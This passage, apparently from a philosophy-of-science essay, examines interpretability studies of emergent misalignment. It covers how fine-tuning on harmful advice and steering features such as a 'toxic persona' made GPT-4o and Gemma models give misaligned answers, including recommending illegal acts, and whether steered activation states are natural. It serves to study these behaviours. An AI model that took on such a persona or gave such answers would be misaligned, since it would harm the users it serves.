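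In this study, the choice of which feature to steer comes closest to being a causally specific variable. Steering the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Still, no single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, which answers the suspicion that such a feature is only a convenient description of a model that has already gone wrong. If the directions are already there, fine-tuning mostly changes how active they are. Similarly, nerve and muscle cells have largely the same genes but differ in which ones are active.

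Vetter and colleagues ran similar experiments on four open models. They compared copies fine-tuned on harmful advice with copies fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, so that the comparison would not pick out a feature for, say, medical language. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, while the copies trained on good advice did so at most once in 240 answers.

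The researchers then picked 126 features whose activity differed between the copies and whose labels suggested a connection with misalignment. Only 25 of them produced misaligned answers when steered. The size of the change in a feature's activity did not predict how well it steered. This illustrates Waters's requirement that a cause make a difference as well as vary. When the researchers steered features drawn at random from those that had changed most, they almost never got misaligned answers, so the successes were not just a side effect of disturbing the network.

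Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent, while fine-tuning raised it to at most 35 percent. The measure that Griffiths and colleagues proposed allows these causes to be compared with DNA and splicing. If an experimenter flips a coin to choose between fine-tuning on good and harmful advice, and the rates are 0 and 35 percent, the training data carry about 0.20 bits of information about whether an answer is misaligned. If she flips a coin to decide whether to steer, and the rates are 0 and 62 percent, the feature carries about 0.41 bits. Both act as fairly unreliable switches. The comparison favours steering because the researchers searched for the most effective feature and strength.

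A feature can cause misalignment without being the one through which the training data caused it. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature that produced the most misaligned answers did not reliably remove misalignment when the researchers turned it down in the fine-tuned copies. Turning down a different feature, associated with megalomaniac declarations, brought the rate of misaligned answers close to 1 percent. In Waters's terms, the first feature may be little more than a potential difference maker for the misalignment that fine-tuning produced.

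Training can make a feature more active without reliably making the model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the 1,000 that most activated each of 23 features, then fine-tuned the models on each set. The feature became more active in 21 cases. But for the three features they examined further, training on the human-written text mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned, even after the researchers arranged the text as questions and answers.

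When Gemma 3 was instead trained on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents, up to 10 percent of its answers were misaligned and most of the rest were coherent. With similar material based on random documents, 4 percent were misaligned. The subject matter therefore made a difference, but so did the format or the wording, and the experiment does not separate the effects of format and wording.

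### Whether steered states occur in ordinary use

Weber would ask whether these interventions are normal, meaning whether natural processes could produce the same change and the organism could survive it. For language models, the rough counterpart of survival is staying coherent, since a model that produces gibberish no longer does what anyone wanted to explain. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

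The counterpart of the first condition is that some prompt could put the model in the same state as steering does. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, moving a state produced by a prompt along a feature's direction almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces exactly. The basic reason is that there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, but activations lie in a continuous space, so nearly every point in it corresponds to no prompt.

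However, an exact match is a very strict standard. A state that differed from a natural one by a billionth would fail it, even if the model behaved identically. It matters more whether steered states are *close* to natural ones, which the theorem does not settle. In the researchers' experiments on three small models, steered activations were far from those of any token they tried. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which does not produce the steered behaviour. This suggests that steering did not simply imitate some other prompt, although nobody could test every possible prompt.

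Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods of intervention, one of which uses sparse autoencoders, push activations away from their natural range. They call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, since the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there is nothing to check a proposed test against.

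The toxic persona feature may also matter in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues found that it is strongly active, without steering, on prompts that tell a model to play an unrestrained character. A stricter experiment would set the feature only to levels it reaches on real prompts.

Even then, the overall state might be unnatural, because a normal value for one feature can be abnormal in combination with the others. In a geometrical example from Grant and colleagues, all of a model's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural states when training an intervention. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought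 the altered states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.
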